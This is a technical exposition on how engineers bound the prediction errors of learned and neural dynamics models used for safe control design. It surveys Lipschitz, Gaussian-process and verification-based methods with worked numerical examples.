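Even a model that fits its recordings very closely may be useless for designing a controller. Åström and Murray give a well-known example in their textbook *Feedback Systems*. It compares two plants, written as transfer functions, in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time:

100/(s+1) and 100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²)

The simple plant, 100/(s+1), follows the equation ẏ = −y + 100u. The lagged plant is the same, except that the input first passes through two delays of 0.025 seconds each, as it might with a slow valve.

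If the input switches from 0 to 1 and stays there, both outputs rise to 100 over a few seconds and never differ by more than about 4.5. *When are two systems similar?*, a page in the documentation of the control software library JuliaControl, works through this example and adds noise to simulated data from the simple plant. With typical noise of 2 units, it would be very difficult to tell which plant fits the data better.

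Unity feedback sets the input to the target r minus the output, u = r − y. The simple plant then becomes ẏ = −101y + 100r and settles near its target within a few hundredths of a second. The lagged plant becomes unstable. Its output oscillates about seven times per second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second. With a gain K in place of the 100 in its numerator, the lagged plant is stable under this feedback only when K is below about 84.

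A total lag of 0.05 seconds has little effect on a plant that takes seconds to respond. Under feedback, though, the simple plant responds in about 0.01 seconds, so a correction that arrives 0.05 seconds late pushes the output in the wrong direction.

Suppose the model g is the simple plant and the real plant f is the lagged one. Just after the input switches, the model predicts that y rises at 100 units per second while the real output isn't rising, so the error is 100 units per second. This error lasts for less than a tenth of a second and barely affects the average over a six-second recording, but a worst-case bound would have to include it. Under feedback the input changes all the time, so the error keeps recurring.

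Conversely, the plants 100/(s−1) and 100/(s+1) produce very different recordings by themselves, because the first is unstable, but they behave almost identically under unity feedback. The ν-gap measures how differently two plants behave under feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. JuliaControl calculates a ν-gap of 0.02 for this pair and 0.89 for the simple and lagged plants.

A controller that stabilises a model with a large enough margin also stabilises every plant within a certain ν-gap of it. However, calculating the gap requires knowing the plant's dynamics f as well as the model, and engineers don't know f. They can instead choose a more cautious controller. For example, lowering the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 makes the lagged plant stable too.

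### A new controller visits new states

The recordings for a learned model usually come from a machine that is already under control. Fagiano and Novara note that engineers need a stable system to collect data. For plants that would otherwise diverge, Novara and Milanese suggest using a preliminary controller, which can be a human operator. The recordings therefore contain only the inputs that the controller applied in the states the plant reached.

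The safety filter in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' example failed because its error bound was based on inputs unlike the one the filter applied. Recordings with a limited range of inputs can even hide a model's error completely. Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with an old controller that sets u = −0.5x. In every recording, the state shrinks to 0.7 times its previous value at each step. The model g(x,u) = 0.2x − u also gives 0.7x for these inputs, so its error is exactly zero on every recorded step, although it has the wrong sign on the input. An engineer using this model to design a better controller would choose u = 0.2x, which the model predicts will bring the state to zero in one step. On the real plant, the state instead grows by 40% at every step.

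Adding small random changes to the old controller's inputs would expose this mistake, because x and u would no longer always vary together. The positive results of Musavi and colleagues also cover such inputs. But the changes must be small enough to be safe, so the recordings still cover only a narrow band of inputs around the old controller's.

A new controller also changes which states the plant reaches. A cruise control that keeps a gap of 1.4 seconds will sometimes be close behind a braking car at high speed, in states that an older controller with a gap of 2 seconds avoided. Held-out recordings from the older controller can't reveal model errors in those states. Any such error also changes the car's next state, which may be even further from the recordings.

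Optimisation makes this worse. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, and the model is accurate for 999 of them but wrongly predicts an excellent result for the last. The planner will choose that one, so the model can be wrong about every plan the planner chooses even if it is accurate for 99.9% of the plans compared.

Engineers can record new data under the new controller and retrain the model, but the next controller, designed from the retrained model, may visit other states. They could instead restrict every controller to a fixed D, but then ε has to hold for all states and inputs in D, including those no controller has tried.

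## Bounds from smoothness assumptions and dense data

Measurements alone cannot bound a model's error at the points between them, so engineers usually assume a limit on how fast the error can change. They can express that limit as a Lipschitz constant or as a bound on the error function's norm in a function space. In both cases, the hard part is finding a value large enough to be valid and small enough to be useful.

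### The bound of Knuth and colleagues

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, calculate ε from three numbers. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the discrepancy f − g over D. For any (x,u) in D, let (x′,u′) be the nearest training point. The error at (x,u) can exceed the error at (x′,u′) only by L times the distance between them:

‖f(x,u) − g(x,u)‖ ≤ L·‖(x,u) − (x′,u′)‖ + ‖f(x′,u′) − g(x′,u′)‖

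Let b be the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest training point, and let e be the largest error at a training point in D. Then everywhere in D the error is at most

ε = L·b + e

Their example is a linear model of a plant with one state and no input, with D running from −1 to 2. The error has L = 0.1919, the largest gap is b = 0.3633 and the largest training error is e = 0.1161, so

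ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186

More data would reduce b, which accounts for 0.070 of the bound, but reducing e requires a more accurate model. Engineers can calculate b and e from the training data, but L depends on the plant's behaviour at every point of D. If the true L were twice the value used here, the bound would have to be 0.256.

Training can also make L smaller. Chou and colleagues add to the training loss a penalty on the steepest slope between the errors of any two examples in a batch. This makes the error smoother at the training points and, they hope, between them.

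### Estimating L from maximum slopes

The largest measured slope is a lower bound on L, so Knuth and colleagues estimate how far above it the true value lies. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points from D and run the plant at each point. Calculate the slope of the error between the two points of each pair, and keep the largest slope.
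2. Repeat this for many batches to get a list of maximum slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This distribution has a sharp upper limit, and the fit gives an estimate γ of that limit and a standard error ξ.
4. Compare the fitted distribution with the list using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and stop if the test rejects the fit at the 5% level.
5. Otherwise, take the upper end of a confidence interval, γ + Φ⁻¹(ρ)·ξ, as L. Here ρ is the chosen probability that the estimate is high enough, and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of standard errors (1.96 for ρ = 0.975).

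The method relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Under this theorem, if the distribution of the batch maxima converges as the batches grow, it must approach one of three types. Only the reverse Weibull type has a finite upper limit, which here is L, the steepest slope in D.

In 1996, Wood and Zhang estimated Lipschitz constants by applying extreme value theory to slopes between pairs of points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) adapted the method to image classifiers with a score called CLEVER, which uses sampled gradients to estimate the size of the smallest input change that could alter the classifier's answer. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that the score can overestimate this size when the gradients at the sampled points are misleading. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still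 lists the approach among methods for estimating Lipschitz constants.

### Keeping the plant inside the trusted domain

Knuth and colleagues build D from balls of radius r around the training points, leaving out points where the model's error is unusually large. Every point of D is then within r of a training point, so b is at most r and ε is at most L·r + e. If L is below 1, choosing

r > e / (1 − L)

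makes r larger than ε. A planned state and input within r − ε of one training point then has a margin of at least ε to the edge of D. With the constants of the example and r = 0.2, ε is at most 0.155, so the planner can use points within 0.045 of a training point.

The planner also checks that the controller can steer the plant back to the plan in one step. Suppose the model is g(x,u) = 1.1x + u, the plant is the same plus 0.02, and the plan is to stay at x = 1 by applying u = −0.1. After one step the plant is at 1.02. The controller measures this and solves 1.1 × 1.02 + u = 1, which gives u = −0.122. The model predicts that this input returns the state to 1, but the plant ends up at 1.02 again. Without the correction, the drift would grow to 0.042 and then 0.066. This feedback sets the multiplier in the recursion for compounding error to zero, so the plant is never more than ε from the plan.

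To make the equation easy to solve, Knuth and colleagues use models that are linear in the input, g(x,u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u. The correction must also stay within the actuators' limits. Knuth and colleagues take a published result on perturbed linear equations, which shows that the correction is no larger than

‖g₁⁺‖ε(L₁‖u‖ + L₀) / (1 − ‖g₁⁺‖L₁ε)

where L₀ and L₁ are the Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁, and g₁⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of g₁, which converts a desired change of state into an input. The planner rejects any step for which the planned input plus this correction could exceed the limits, or for which the denominator is not positive.

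The guarantee therefore needs three Lipschitz constants, L, L₀ and L₁. If the estimates are independent and each is high enough with probability ρ, then all three are high enough with probability ρ³, which is about 93% for ρ = 0.975. The model's weights are known, so in principle L₀ and L₁ could be bounded with certainty, but the exact method Knuth and colleagues considered could not handle networks as large as theirs.

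The 93% is the confidence that the estimates are high enough, not the share of runs that will be safe. If they are high enough, every run is safe, however long it lasts. Otherwise, the guarantee does not hold for any run.

### Results on three simulated systems

Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with an ordinary one that used the learned model but ignored D and did not check for a valid correction. For the first two systems, they ran the ordinary planner with two models, one of them trained on all the data, and used the result with the smaller error. For the arm, they ran it only with a model trained on all the data. The table shows the largest distance between the plan and the plant during a run with feedback on.

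| System | Guaranteed ε | Their planner, worst run | Ordinary planner, average run | Ordinary planner, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state system, 70 tasks | 0.215 | 0.199 | 8.7 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, six states, 100 tasks | 0.134 | 0.011 | 10.6 | 153 |
| Kuka arm, seven joints, 25 runs | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.09 | 1.27 |

(The paper gives the quadrotor's worst error as 0.011 in one place and 0.008 in another.)

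With this feedback, the distance from the plan after each step is exactly the model's error on that step, so every run tests ε directly. The error never exceeded ε in any run. In a separate test with a table in the way, the arm followed 20 plans without a collision. Its largest error was 0.107 against an ε of 0.111, so slightly underestimating L could have invalidated the guarantee. The quadrotor avoided the obstacles in all 500 plans. The ordinary planner collided in both settings.

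Feedback was necessary on the two-state system. When the plant followed the careful planner's inputs without corrections, the state drifted out of D and then diverged, resulting in an average error of 12.8.

The quadrotor's bound required 9 million training samples and another million to estimate L, even though the drone stayed near hover and part of the model was assumed known. The estimate was L = 0.216, so b could have been as large as 0.62 without raising ε above 0.134. A smooth error therefore allows large gaps in the data, but only if the estimate of L is correct.

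### How far the guarantee can be trusted

The theorem about maxima holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that their probability does too. For one of the arm's models, they estimated L from 275 samples. Those give 137 independent pairs, enough for about 11 batches of 12, which is far from that limit.

Passing the goodness-of-fit test means only that the maxima did not clearly contradict the fitted distribution. The test is also more lenient than its 5% level suggests, because the algorithm fits and tests the distribution on the same maxima. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty of the fit, and for the two-state system it added 0.6% to the estimate.

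If the error changes slowly almost everywhere but steeply in one small region, and no sample lands in that region, the estimate of L will be far too low. All the maxima will come from the part where the error changes slowly, and the fit to them can still be excellent. As in the last section's example, a million random samples can easily miss a region with a millionth of the volume. For the quadrotor, with six states and six inputs, such a region could be almost a third as wide as the domain in every direction.

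The proof also seems to have a gap. The planner leaves a margin of ε to the edge of D to allow for a tracking error of ε in the state, but the feedback also changes the input. In the example above, the state is off by 0.02 and the input by 0.022, so together they are about 0.03 from the planned point, and the plant could be operating outside D. The later planner of Chou and colleagues closes the gap by subtracting both the tracking error and the size of the feedback from r.

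The method also requires a deterministic plant, because noise makes the measured slopes meaningless. For example, if two points are 0.001 apart and each measurement can be off by 0.01, the measured slope can be as high as 20 even if the model is perfect. The method also needs at least as many inputs as states, a condition that Chou and colleagues later removed. An arm whose controller sets the joint speeds directly meets this condition, but the cruise-control car, with six states and one input, does not.

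All the experiments were simulations. Drawing the random samples from all over D would be much harder on a real machine, as it would be for the later tests by Chou and colleagues.

### Set-membership identification

The formula L·b + e combines the largest gap with the largest training error, even if they occur in different parts of D. Set-membership identification, also called Lipschitz interpolation or kinky inference, instead uses each measurement separately and allows for noise. It needs a bound L on the slope of the unknown function and a bound η on the measurement noise. Control engineers know the method mainly from a 2004 paper by Milanese and Novara.

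To bound a model's error, engineers can apply the method to the discrepancy, one component at a time. Let zᵢ be the state and input of measurement i, and let yᵢ be the measured discrepancy there. The true discrepancy at any other point z must lie between a lower and an upper envelope:

lower(z) = the largest of yᵢ − η − L‖z − zᵢ‖ over all i

upper(z) = the smallest of yᵢ + η + L‖z − zᵢ‖ over all i

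Each measurement bounds the discrepancy with one cone above its reading and one below. At any point, the tightest bounds are the lowest upper cone and the highest lower cone. The midpoint of these two bounds is the best worst-case estimate of the discrepancy, and its error is at most half the gap between them.

Suppose a car's measured acceleration exceeds the model's by 0.10 m/s² at 20 m/s and by 0.30 m/s² at 21 m/s. Let η = 0.05 m/s², and suppose the discrepancy changes by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 20.4 m/s, the reading at 20 m/s gives an upper limit of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35, and the reading at 21 m/s gives 0.65. The upper envelope is the smaller of these, 0.35, and the lower envelope is −0.05. Engineers could use ε = 0.35 at this speed, or add the envelopes' midpoint, 0.15, to the model's prediction and use ε = 0.20.

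Between 20 and 21 m/s, the upper envelope peaks at 0.50 and the lower envelope never falls below −0.10, so ε = 0.50 is valid throughout the interval. The formula L·b + e, with the noise limit added to e, gives a looser bound of 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. The envelopes give a tighter bound because the largest gap and the largest reading occur in different places.

The quality of the envelopes depends on the value chosen for L. In *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates*, Maddalena and Jones (2020) describe the usual choice as an ad hoc estimate plus a safety margin. They proved that as L increases, the midpoint of the envelopes approaches a nearest-neighbour model, which repeats the closest reading. With L = 50 in the car example, the midpoint at 20.4 m/s is 0.10 m/s², the same as the reading at 20 m/s, and the envelopes are 40 m/s² apart. An overly cautious L therefore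 keeps the bound valid but makes both the bound and the correction useless.

If L is large enough, the midpoint converges to the true function as data accumulate. *Lipschitz Interpolation* proves this for bounded random noise, provided the samples fill the whole region. The speed of convergence depends on how often the noise comes close to its limits, because readings with nearly the largest possible noise are the ones that tighten the envelopes.

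A small error can still have a steep slope. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A controller that uses the model to predict how strongly the plant responds to an input could then act on a badly wrong value. Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019) therefore fit a function and its derivatives together in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*. They assume that the slopes of the error also change at a limited rate, which lets them bound the error in both. The derivative data usually have to be estimated from the ordinary measurements, which adds error.

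### Gaussian-process and kernel bounds

Gaussian-process regression predicts an unknown function from noisy samples and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Engineers often use it to learn the error of a known model. They choose a kernel k(z,z′), a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related. A common choice is exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the relation weakens with distance.

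Let y be the list of measured discrepancies, K the matrix of kernel values between the sample points, k(z) the list of kernel values between z and the samples, and λ the assumed noise variance. The prediction μ and the spread σ are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z,z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(z)

The measurements y do not appear in the second formula. For a fixed kernel, the spread therefore depends on where the samples are and not on what they showed, so it can be just as small for a rough function as for a smooth one. To turn it into an error bound, engineers multiply it by a factor β. With d for the true discrepancy, the statement is

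|d(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) for every z in D, with probability at least 1 − δ

Adding μ to the model then gives a corrected model with an error of at most βσ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss several formulas for β. One that is easy to calculate, for λ below 1, is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ)

R describes how large the noise tends to be, and the square root grows with more data. B is an upper limit on the norm of d in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions defined by the kernel. For a function of the form d(z) = Σ αᵢk(z,zᵢ), the squared norm is ΣΣ αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ,zⱼ). The norm is large for functions that have large values or vary quickly compared with the kernel.

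The norm limits how fast the function can change:

|d(z) − d(z′)| ≤ B·√(k(z,z) + k(z′,z′) − 2k(z,z′))

For the kernel above with ℓ = 1, the square root is almost exactly 0.1 for two points 0.1 apart. If B = 5, the discrepancy can differ by at most 0.5 between them, the same limit that a Lipschitz constant of 5 gives. B therefore plays the same role as L but is harder to relate to anything an engineer can measure.

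Even with a correct B, the choice of formula affects how often the controller succeeds. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tests several bounds on a system with a known part, 0.5x + u − 1, and an unknown part, exp(−x²)·sin(10x). A safe controller succeeded least often with an older bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, which is also the source of the formula above.

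### The norm is usually a guess

Fiedler and colleagues examined SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning controllers on real machines. It tests a new setting only if a Gaussian-process lower bound on the machine's performance is above a safety threshold. The safety guarantee holds only with a valid β, but as far as they could find, every implementation had instead used a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4.

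To see whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function left its supposed bounds somewhere in 27% of cases on average. The rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so an engineer who found that β = 2 worked on one machine would have little evidence that it would work on the next. They then ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on one function 10,000 times, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

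Calculating β properly fixed this when the norm was known, but it seldom is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a bound on the norm from what they know about a machine. They also report that setting B too low leads to safety violations. The problem also arises in predictive control with learned models, where the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the search for a norm bound largely unsolved and notes that people use constant factors instead.

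### Attempts to avoid guessing

*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives error bounds that do not involve a norm by treating the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process itself. The probability in these bounds covers plants as well as noise, so a bound that holds for 99% of functions drawn from the process may fail every time for the one machine on the test bench. The bounds also depend on choosing the right kernel. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) relaxes this requirement by calculating a confidence region for hyperparameters such as the length scale, though the type of kernel still has to be right.

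Others try to estimate the norm from data. This has the same difficulty as estimating L, because the smoothest function through the data has a norm no larger than the true one. *PACSBO* (2024) generates random functions that fit the measurements and assumes that their average norm is at least the true one. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. It generates 1,000 such functions, discards a few with the largest norms, and uses the largest norm that remains.

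In a test on 200 functions, Tokmak and colleagues' estimate was too low twice, well within the 10% they allowed. But the test functions were random combinations of kernels, much like those used to make the estimate, so the test was unlikely to reveal a failure of the assumption. They accept that in practice nobody can draw from the distribution that produced the real function, and that they are in effect imposing a prior belief on it. On hardware, they tuned a pendulum's balancing controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

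Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, instead estimate a function's norm from how the norm of the smoothest fit rises as the data become denser. For certain kernels of limited smoothness, they prove that the amount by which the fit's norm falls below the function's shrinks as a power of the largest gap between samples, provided the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They fit that power law to several data sets and extrapolate to a gap of zero.

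The method was very accurate on simple test functions. One version of the algorithm is designed to give an upper limit, and it did so in 15 of the 16 cases with a known norm. In the other case, the estimate was 4.49873 and the true value was 4.49880, although Wenzel and colleagues write that this version always gave an upper limit. The shortfall is negligible, but it confirms their caveat that the method remains partly a heuristic with finitely many samples.

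The method also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, so for now it is limited to functions of a few variables. Wenzel and colleagues demonstrated it on the control law of a simulated chemical reactor, which a computer can evaluate as often and as exactly as needed. Measurements of a real plant are limited in number and contain noise.

Fiedler and colleagues propose dropping the norm from the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO, still uses a Gaussian process to decide which settings look promising, but it tests a setting only if a known Lipschitz constant and noise limit imply it is safe, as in set-membership identification. A poor choice of β can then waste experiments but not make them unsafe. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the idea to several safety limits at once.

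Tokmak and colleagues object that a Lipschitz constant L is about as hard to estimate as a norm. The objection is fair if both have to come from data. Fiedler and colleagues concede that sampling won't work for their task, because every sample used to estimate L would already have to be safe. They still prefer L because it has a physical meaning, a maximum rate of change, which engineers can sometimes work out from known physics or a detailed simulator. The guarantee then depends on how closely those equations or that simulator match the real machine.

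## Bounds proved against known equations or a simulator

Estimating a Lipschitz constant from samples is risky because the plant's behaviour between samples is unknown. This problem goes away if the network g only has to approximate something known completely, such as a set of trusted equations h. A computer can analyse a formula over a whole region, so it can prove a bound on ‖h − g‖ without samples.

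One reason to replace known equations with a network is speed, because a small network can run much faster than a detailed simulator. Another is that the equations often contain square roots, exponentials and nested functions that reachability programs handle badly. A network built from max(z,0) consists of linear pieces, which are easier to analyse.

### Neural abstractions

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, used networks in this way to check the safety of nonlinear equations. A neural abstraction of h is a network g together with a number ε for which

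‖h(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in D

If the equations already include an unknown disturbance of size δ, the network has to stay within ε − δ instead. Treating the error as a disturbance, as in the earlier safety analysis, means that a safety proof for the disturbed network also covers h. To build the abstraction, a program alternates between training and checking:

1. Evaluate h at sample points in D and train g to make the average error small.
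2. Choose an ε slightly above the largest error at the sample points.
3. Ask a solver whether any x in D has ‖h(x) − g(x)‖ > ε.
4. If the solver finds such a counterexample, add it and some points near it to the training data, and return to step 1.
5. If the solver proves that there is no counterexample, stop. The bound ε is valid throughout D.

Step 3 uses dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Given a formula about real numbers, dReal searches for values that make it true or proves that none exist. Engineers cannot use this method on a real plant because they have no formula for f to give the solver.

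Each neuron in g is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons. The network for a simplified jet engine has 26 neurons and therefore 67 million possible patterns, but only 8 occur in D. Abate and colleagues list the patterns that occur and pass the resulting piecewise linear system to SpaceEx, a reachability program for such systems.

They compared this method with Flow*, a mature program that works directly on nonlinear equations. Flow* was faster on two of the six test systems. On the jet engine, for example, it took 1.3 seconds, while the neural abstraction method took 215. Flow* failed on a third system, which contains a sine of an exponential, and could not handle the other three because their slopes become infinite at some point. The neural abstractions led to a safety proof for all six systems, in at most 308 seconds each.

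One of the three systems with infinite slopes is a water tank whose level follows ẋ = 1.5 − √x. The square root gets steeper without limit as the tank empties, so h − g has no finite Lipschitz constant L there, and the formula L·b + e from the last section gives no bound. The error can still be small. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) presents a 12-neuron network that stays within 0.1 of this equation for every level from 0 to 2.

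They also compared different types of network on a two-variable system. Networks with a constant output in each region had an average error bound of 1.97 (summed over both variables), and the whole analysis took 33 seconds. The bound was 0.12 for piecewise-linear networks and 0.08 for smooth networks, but the analysis took 86 and 368 seconds, respectively. A crude network can therefore save time, but only if the safety margin is wide enough for its larger ε.

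The solver becomes much slower as systems and networks grow. The largest system Edwards and colleagues tried had six variables. Five of its equations were linear, but three runs still exceeded the half-hour limit.

### Splitting the domain into boxes

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) avoids the nonlinear solver by dividing D into boxes and replacing h in each box with a linear function plus a proved margin. The network then only has to be compared with a linear function, which programs for verifying networks do well.

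They first train the network with a loss that includes the worst error as well as the average:

loss = average of ‖h(x) − g(x)‖ + 0.001 × largest error in the batch

Mathiesen and colleagues report that the second term greatly reduces the number of samples they need. Training uses 4,096 new points in each of 50,000 rounds, or about 205 million evaluations of h. A real plant sampled 50 times per second would take 47 days to supply that many.

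After training, the program takes a box with centre c and applies Taylor's theorem:

h(x) = h(c) + h′(c)(x − c) + r, where |r| ≤ ½M‖x − c‖²

Here h′(c) is the matrix of slopes at the centre, and M bounds how fast those slopes change within the box. The program can compute a range for the remainder r from the formula for h. Halving the width of a box cuts the bound on r to a quarter.

The drag term in the cruise-control equations, 0.0001v², makes a simple example. Suppose a network approximates it for speeds from 0 to 30 m/s with two straight pieces:

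g(v) = 0.0015v + 0.003 · max(v − 15, 0)

To prove ε = 0.01, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with one box from 0 to 30 m/s and takes the tangent to the drag curve at 15. The curve rises as much as 0.0225 above this tangent. That is more than ε, so the program splits the box in two without looking at the network.
2. In the box from 0 to 15, it takes the tangent at 7.5. The curve is now between 0 and 0.0056 above the tangent.
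3. The verifier finds that the network is exactly 0.0056 above the same tangent throughout the box. The network and the curve therefore differ by at most 0.0056, and the program certifies the box.
4. The box from 15 to 30 gives the same result, so the bound holds everywhere.

A bound of ε = 0.005 would be false, because the error at 7.5 m/s is 0.0056. The program would split the boxes again, and the verifier would return speeds at which the error might exceed 0.005. The program would then evaluate the real formula at each of these speeds. At 4.8 m/s the error is only 0.0049, so this would be a false alarm caused by the linear approximation, and the program would split the box further. At 7.5 m/s the error does exceed the bound, so the program would record a counterexample.

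The program checks each output of the network separately and splits boxes mainly along the variables that make that output nonlinear. An equation that is linear in all its variables may need only one box. The boxes are independent, so several processor cores can check them at once.

### Results and their limits

Mathiesen and colleagues tested ten systems, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. On an ordinary eight-core desktop processor, their program certified the full domain for all ten. The slowest to certify was a spacecraft with a low-thrust engine, which has five states and two inputs and took 94.5 seconds. The dReal solver hit its one-hour limit on this system and seven others. On the water tank, it took 459 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for the new method.

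These times depend on how small an ε the program has to prove. For the jet engine, ε was 0.012, which is tight given that the rates of change reach about 4. Mathiesen and colleagues list the bound for the other nine systems but not for the spacecraft, so although the method handled seven dimensions in 94.5 seconds, their results don't show how accurate the certified network was.

In another test, the reference h was itself a network with 4.2 million parameters, which Mathiesen and colleagues trained on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. They trained a second network with 67,000 parameters to copy the first, and proved that the two differ by at most 0.6 over a domain 60 units wide in each variable. The program used CROWN's linear bounds in place of the Taylor formula, because a network of this type has no second derivative. It processed 3.5 million boxes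 in 89 hours and 13 minutes. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), abstraction methods tend to need a lot of time or memory.

The third test shows most clearly that a small average error does not rule out larger errors on some predictions. The network takes the starting state of a two-variable system and predicts the next 50 states, up to one second ahead. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The program tried to prove that no prediction is off by more than 0.1, and found 29 violations. All of them came from two starting states near a corner of the domain, which training data often cover poorly.

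The program still certified 99.03% of the domain in 163 seconds. Engineers could therefore leave the other 0.97% out of the trusted domain or accept a larger ε there. An SMT solver would have returned one counterexample without showing where the network is accurate.

The bound covers all 50 steps directly, so engineers do not need the recursion for compounding error within that second. This was possible only because the test system has an exact solution that fits in a short formula. Most equations of motion have no such solution, so the program would also have to bound the error of a numerical solver.

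A proof can also bound some of that numerical error. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, compare a continuous-time network model ẋ = g(x) with a single Euler step of length one, x + g(x). By Taylor's theorem, the difference is ½g′(x)g(x) at some unknown point x on the path. They compute a set containing the whole path and bound the difference by the expression's range over that set. If one model's reachable set is still safe after being enlarged by that range, the other model is safe too. For a step of length Δt, the factor ½ becomes ½Δt². If a car's deceleration changes by at most 5 m/s² every second, an Euler step of 0.1 seconds gets its speed wrong by at most 0.025 m/s.

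Engineers can also certify networks that estimate the state instead of predicting it. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) introduces a bound on such an estimator's long-run error, calculated from three worst-case quantities that a network verifier can certify. In representative simulations of two oscillators, the errors stayed below the bound.

### From the equations to the machine

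All of these proofs are about h, and the plant is f. The two are related by the triangle inequality:

‖f − g‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖ + ‖h − g‖

The methods so far bound only the second term. Suppose the cruise-control car carries a roof box that raises its drag coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.00013. At 30 m/s the equations are then wrong by 0.027, nearly five times the proved bound of 0.0056 on the network's error. The sum is 0.033, and a network that matched the equations exactly would lower it only to 0.027. Once the second term is smaller than the first, spending more computing time to tighten the proved bound gains little.

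The sum is also smaller for networks that imitate the equations than for networks that improve on them. If engineers trained g on recordings from the car with the roof box, it might learn the correct coefficient. A comparison with h would then show an error of 0.027, although the equations would be wrong, not the network. This approach therefore suits a network that is a faster or simpler copy of trusted equations, but not one that engineers trained because they did not trust the equations.

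The error of the compressed Lorenz network also includes the difference between the Lorenz equations and the large network. Nobody has proved a bound on that difference either, and the large network learned only from simulated trajectories, which do not cover the domain evenly.

### Comparing simple equations with a detailed simulator

Engineers can reduce ‖f − h‖ by choosing a better h, such as a simulator that models contact, sensors and motors in detail, but they seldom design controllers on such a simulator because it is too complicated. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, keep a simple set of equations, m, and bound the difference between m and the simulator h. They use a neural network for the bound rather than for the model. For each state and input, the network outputs a number γ(x,u) that should be at least as large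 as the difference.

They run m and h from a grid of states and inputs, where every point of the domain is within b_x of a sampled state and b_u of a sampled input. They then train γ to be at least as large as the difference at every grid point while keeping its highest value low. Between grid points, the bound needs an allowance:

|h − m| ≤ γ(x,u) + L_γ√(b_x² + b_u²) + L_x·b_x + L_u·b_u

Training limits L_γ, the Lipschitz constant of the network γ. L_x and L_u are the Lipschitz constants of the difference with respect to the state and the input. Such a simulator has no convenient formula to analyse, so engineers have to sample it. Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate L_x and L_u with Wood and Zhang's extreme-value method. They describe the guarantee as formal, but it depends on those estimates, and a finite constant may not exist if the simulation includes collisions.

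In one test, the equations described a robot with wheels that let it drive in any direction, and the simulator was Gazebo, which is popular in robotics. A controller designed from the equations alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle. A second controller, which treated γ plus the allowance as a disturbance, drove the robot to its target.

The bound in this test was very loose. With the published constants, the allowance is about 0.2 metres and γ reaches 0.11 metres along one axis, so the bound can reach about 0.3 metres per step, which is as far as the robot can drive along an axis in one step. Most of the allowance comes from L_γ, which was 10. A constant γ of 0.11 metres would have L_γ = 0 and give a bound of about 0.135 metres everywhere, so the network's flexibility made the bound worse.

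Simulators often include random noise because real sensors and motors have it. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) took a controller designed with an earlier gap function that ignored noise and ran it on a TurtleBot in Gazebo 1,000 times from the same starting point. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of the runs. They then bounded the difference between the next state predicted by the equations and the simulator's average next state, which they estimated from 1,000 runs for each state and input. A controller designed with the new bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

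The theorem covers only the average path, with a stated probability of 95.95%. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path still goes safely down the middle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore better evidence about individual runs than the theorem is.

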